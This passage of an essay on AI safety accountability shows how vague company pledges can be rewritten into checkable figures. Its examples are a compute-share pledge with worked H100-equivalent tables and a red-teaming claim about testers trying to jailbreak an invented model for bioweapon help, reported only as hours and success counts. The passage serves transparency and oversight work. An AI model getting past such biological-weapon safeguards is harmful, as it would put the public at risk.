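> From January 1, 2027, to December 31, 2029, Company A will use at least 4 percent of its compute for safety research in 2027, at least 5 percent in 2028 and at least 6 percent in 2029. Each year's total for safety research will be at least 35 million H100-equivalent hours. Compute means the hours of all AI chips that Company A owns or rents, or that contractors run for it, including idle hours. It excludes chips that cloud partners run to sell Company A's models. An hour counts as 1.0 H100-equivalent hours on an H100, 2.3 on a TPUv7 and 0.66 on a Trainium2. For any other chip, the ratio is its peak 8-bit speed divided by the H100's, without any speedup from skipping zeros. Safety research means jobs that fit the attached list of topics. It excludes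 jobs that also make models more capable, customer classifiers, the monitoring of Company A's own agents, and any job whose category is unclear. Within 60 days of the end of each quarter, Company A will publish its hours by chip type for all work, for R&D and for safety research, along with all the other side figures for safety compute. Harlow Audit will give limited assurance on the figures for 2027 and reasonable assurance from 2028. Company A will publish every change to this pledge with the old wording, the date and the reason, and will recalculate earlier figures.

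The percentages are lower than in the vague version because the definition is stricter. Suppose the reports for 2027 add up to these hours:

| Chip | Ratio | All work (million hours) | R&D | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.0 | 400 | 200 | 30 |
| TPUv7 | 2.3 | 150 | 90 | 2 |
| Trainium2 | 0.66 | 200 | 50 | 10 |
| Total in H100-equivalent hours | | 877 | 440 | 41.2 |

A reader can confirm that safety research used 4.7 percent of all compute and 9.4 percent of R&D compute, so the company met both its percentage and its minimum for 2027. Safety researchers got 7.5 percent of the H100 hours but only 1.3 percent of the hours on the newer TPUs. Superalignment's researchers complained about a similar imbalance. Someone who prefers ratios based on memory speed can replace the second column and recalculate. The total corresponds to about 100,000 H100s running all year, which outsiders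 can compare with independent estimates of the company's fleet.

If classifiers and monitoring used another 50 million H100-equivalent hours, the company could have counted them and reported 10.4 percent under the vague pledge, but not under the full version.

Readers still can't tell whether the jobs on the safety line were really safety research, so the verifier has to check that. A company that wants to hide the size of its fleet could publish the table as percentages of total chip-hours. Readers could still calculate every share, but only the verifier could check the minimum in hours.

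### A red-teaming claim, rewritten

The vague claim this time is: "Experts spent more than 1,000 hours red-teaming our new model before release." The full version, for an invented model called K, might be:

> From March 1 to March 26, 2027, 24 people from outside Company A spent 1,040 person-hours actively testing whether Model K would help someone make a biological weapon. Twelve have doctorates in biology and twelve are professional red-teamers. The median tester spent 30 hours and the most active spent 120. These figures exclude testing by Company A's staff. Company A released the model on April 6. A success means one technique that gets detailed answers to all ten test questions. With safeguards on, testers found three against the early version and none against the released version. Separately, scripts made 2.4 million attempts with 14 attack methods, all against the early version. The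 models involved, including the attacking models, used 20,000 H100-equivalent hours.

| Access | Early version (person-hours) | Released version (person-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | 300 | 120 |
| Informed | 260 | 60 |
| Unguarded | 300 | 0 |
| Total | 860 | 180 |

Only 17 percent of the hours went to the model that customers received. The scripts never tested it at all.

The breakdown also lets readers judge how much it means that testers found no techniques in 180 hours against the released version. Testers found three techniques in 560 hours against the early version's safeguards, or one every 187 hours. If the released version were equally weak, and successes came at random at the same rate, 180 hours of testing would still find nothing 38 percent of the time. The result is weak evidence that the safeguards improved, and readers could not have worked that out from "more than 1,000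 hours". A skeptical reader could ask for a few hundred more hours of testing on the released version.

### The case against measuring inputs

All these units except the success counts measure effort, which is a poor guide to results. A company could meet the rewritten compute pledge every quarter and learn nothing useful about safety. Anthropic's two jailbreak exercises in 2024 and 2025 involved similar numbers of hours but had different outcomes.

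The main reply is that companies can control effort, whereas nobody can honestly promise to solve alignment by a certain date. Low figures are also more informative than high ones. A safety team that got 0.1 percent of the compute can't have run large experiments, but one that got 5 percent may have produced excellent research or nothing useful. Input figures therefore work best as minimums. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project has proposed a minimum share of compute for "transparent safety research". If this means research that companies publish, outsiders could judge some of what the compute produced. But long-term safety research has no agreed measure of success, so a compute share may get more attention than it deserves because it is available.

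People also game targets. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming (2025)* describes concern that some red-teaming exercises are more performance than risk reduction, and a lack of consensus on their scope and how to assess them. A target in person-hours could encourage companies to hire many unskilled testers. A compute target could be gamed more crudely. If Company A were 9 million H100-equivalent hours short in December, it could close the gap by running a pointless safety experiment on its whole fleet for less than four days.

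The side figures make such tricks easier to notice. Quarterly reports would show the jump in December, and the testers' expertise and median hours would show who did the work. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent superficial compliance with STREAM by asking specific questions, such as whether somebody independently reviewed the answer key. These measures don't prove that an experiment was pointless, and a company could avoid the December jump by wasting the same compute evenly over the year.

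A more practical worry is that companies may make no pledges at all if they have to be precise. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index (2025)* placed five leading developers in the middle of its ranking and suggested that major companies are avoiding very low scores but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Precision also adds legal risk.

Outsiders lose little when a company withdraws a pledge they could never have checked. The company can also publish its measured share without promising anything, as Anthropic did in September 2026, or pledge a modest figure it is sure to meet. Some critics want more numbers despite the risk. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asks Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

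These replies work less well inside a company, where even a vague promise gives staff something to cite when they ask for chips. They also don't remove the disadvantage of being the first company to adopt strict units, since a strictly measured 4.7 percent looks worse than a rival's undefined 10 percent. A shared standard or a law could fix that, but one company can't do it alone.

Finally, research needs change, so a three-year pledge may commit a company to the wrong kind of work. Gan's economic model is somewhat reassuring. Among the constant-share rules Gan tested, committing before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside unless safety work also advances capabilities. That exception is serious here because Company A gets no credit for mixed research under the strict definition, even if it turns out to be the most valuable safety research.

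The pledge could let the company change the definition with 90 days' notice, provided it publishes figures under both the old and new definitions for the following four quarters. Epoch AI did something similar when it changed its measure of inference capacity. A company could still use the clause to get out of a pledge it no longer wanted to keep, but readers would see how far short of the original target it was when it changed the definition.
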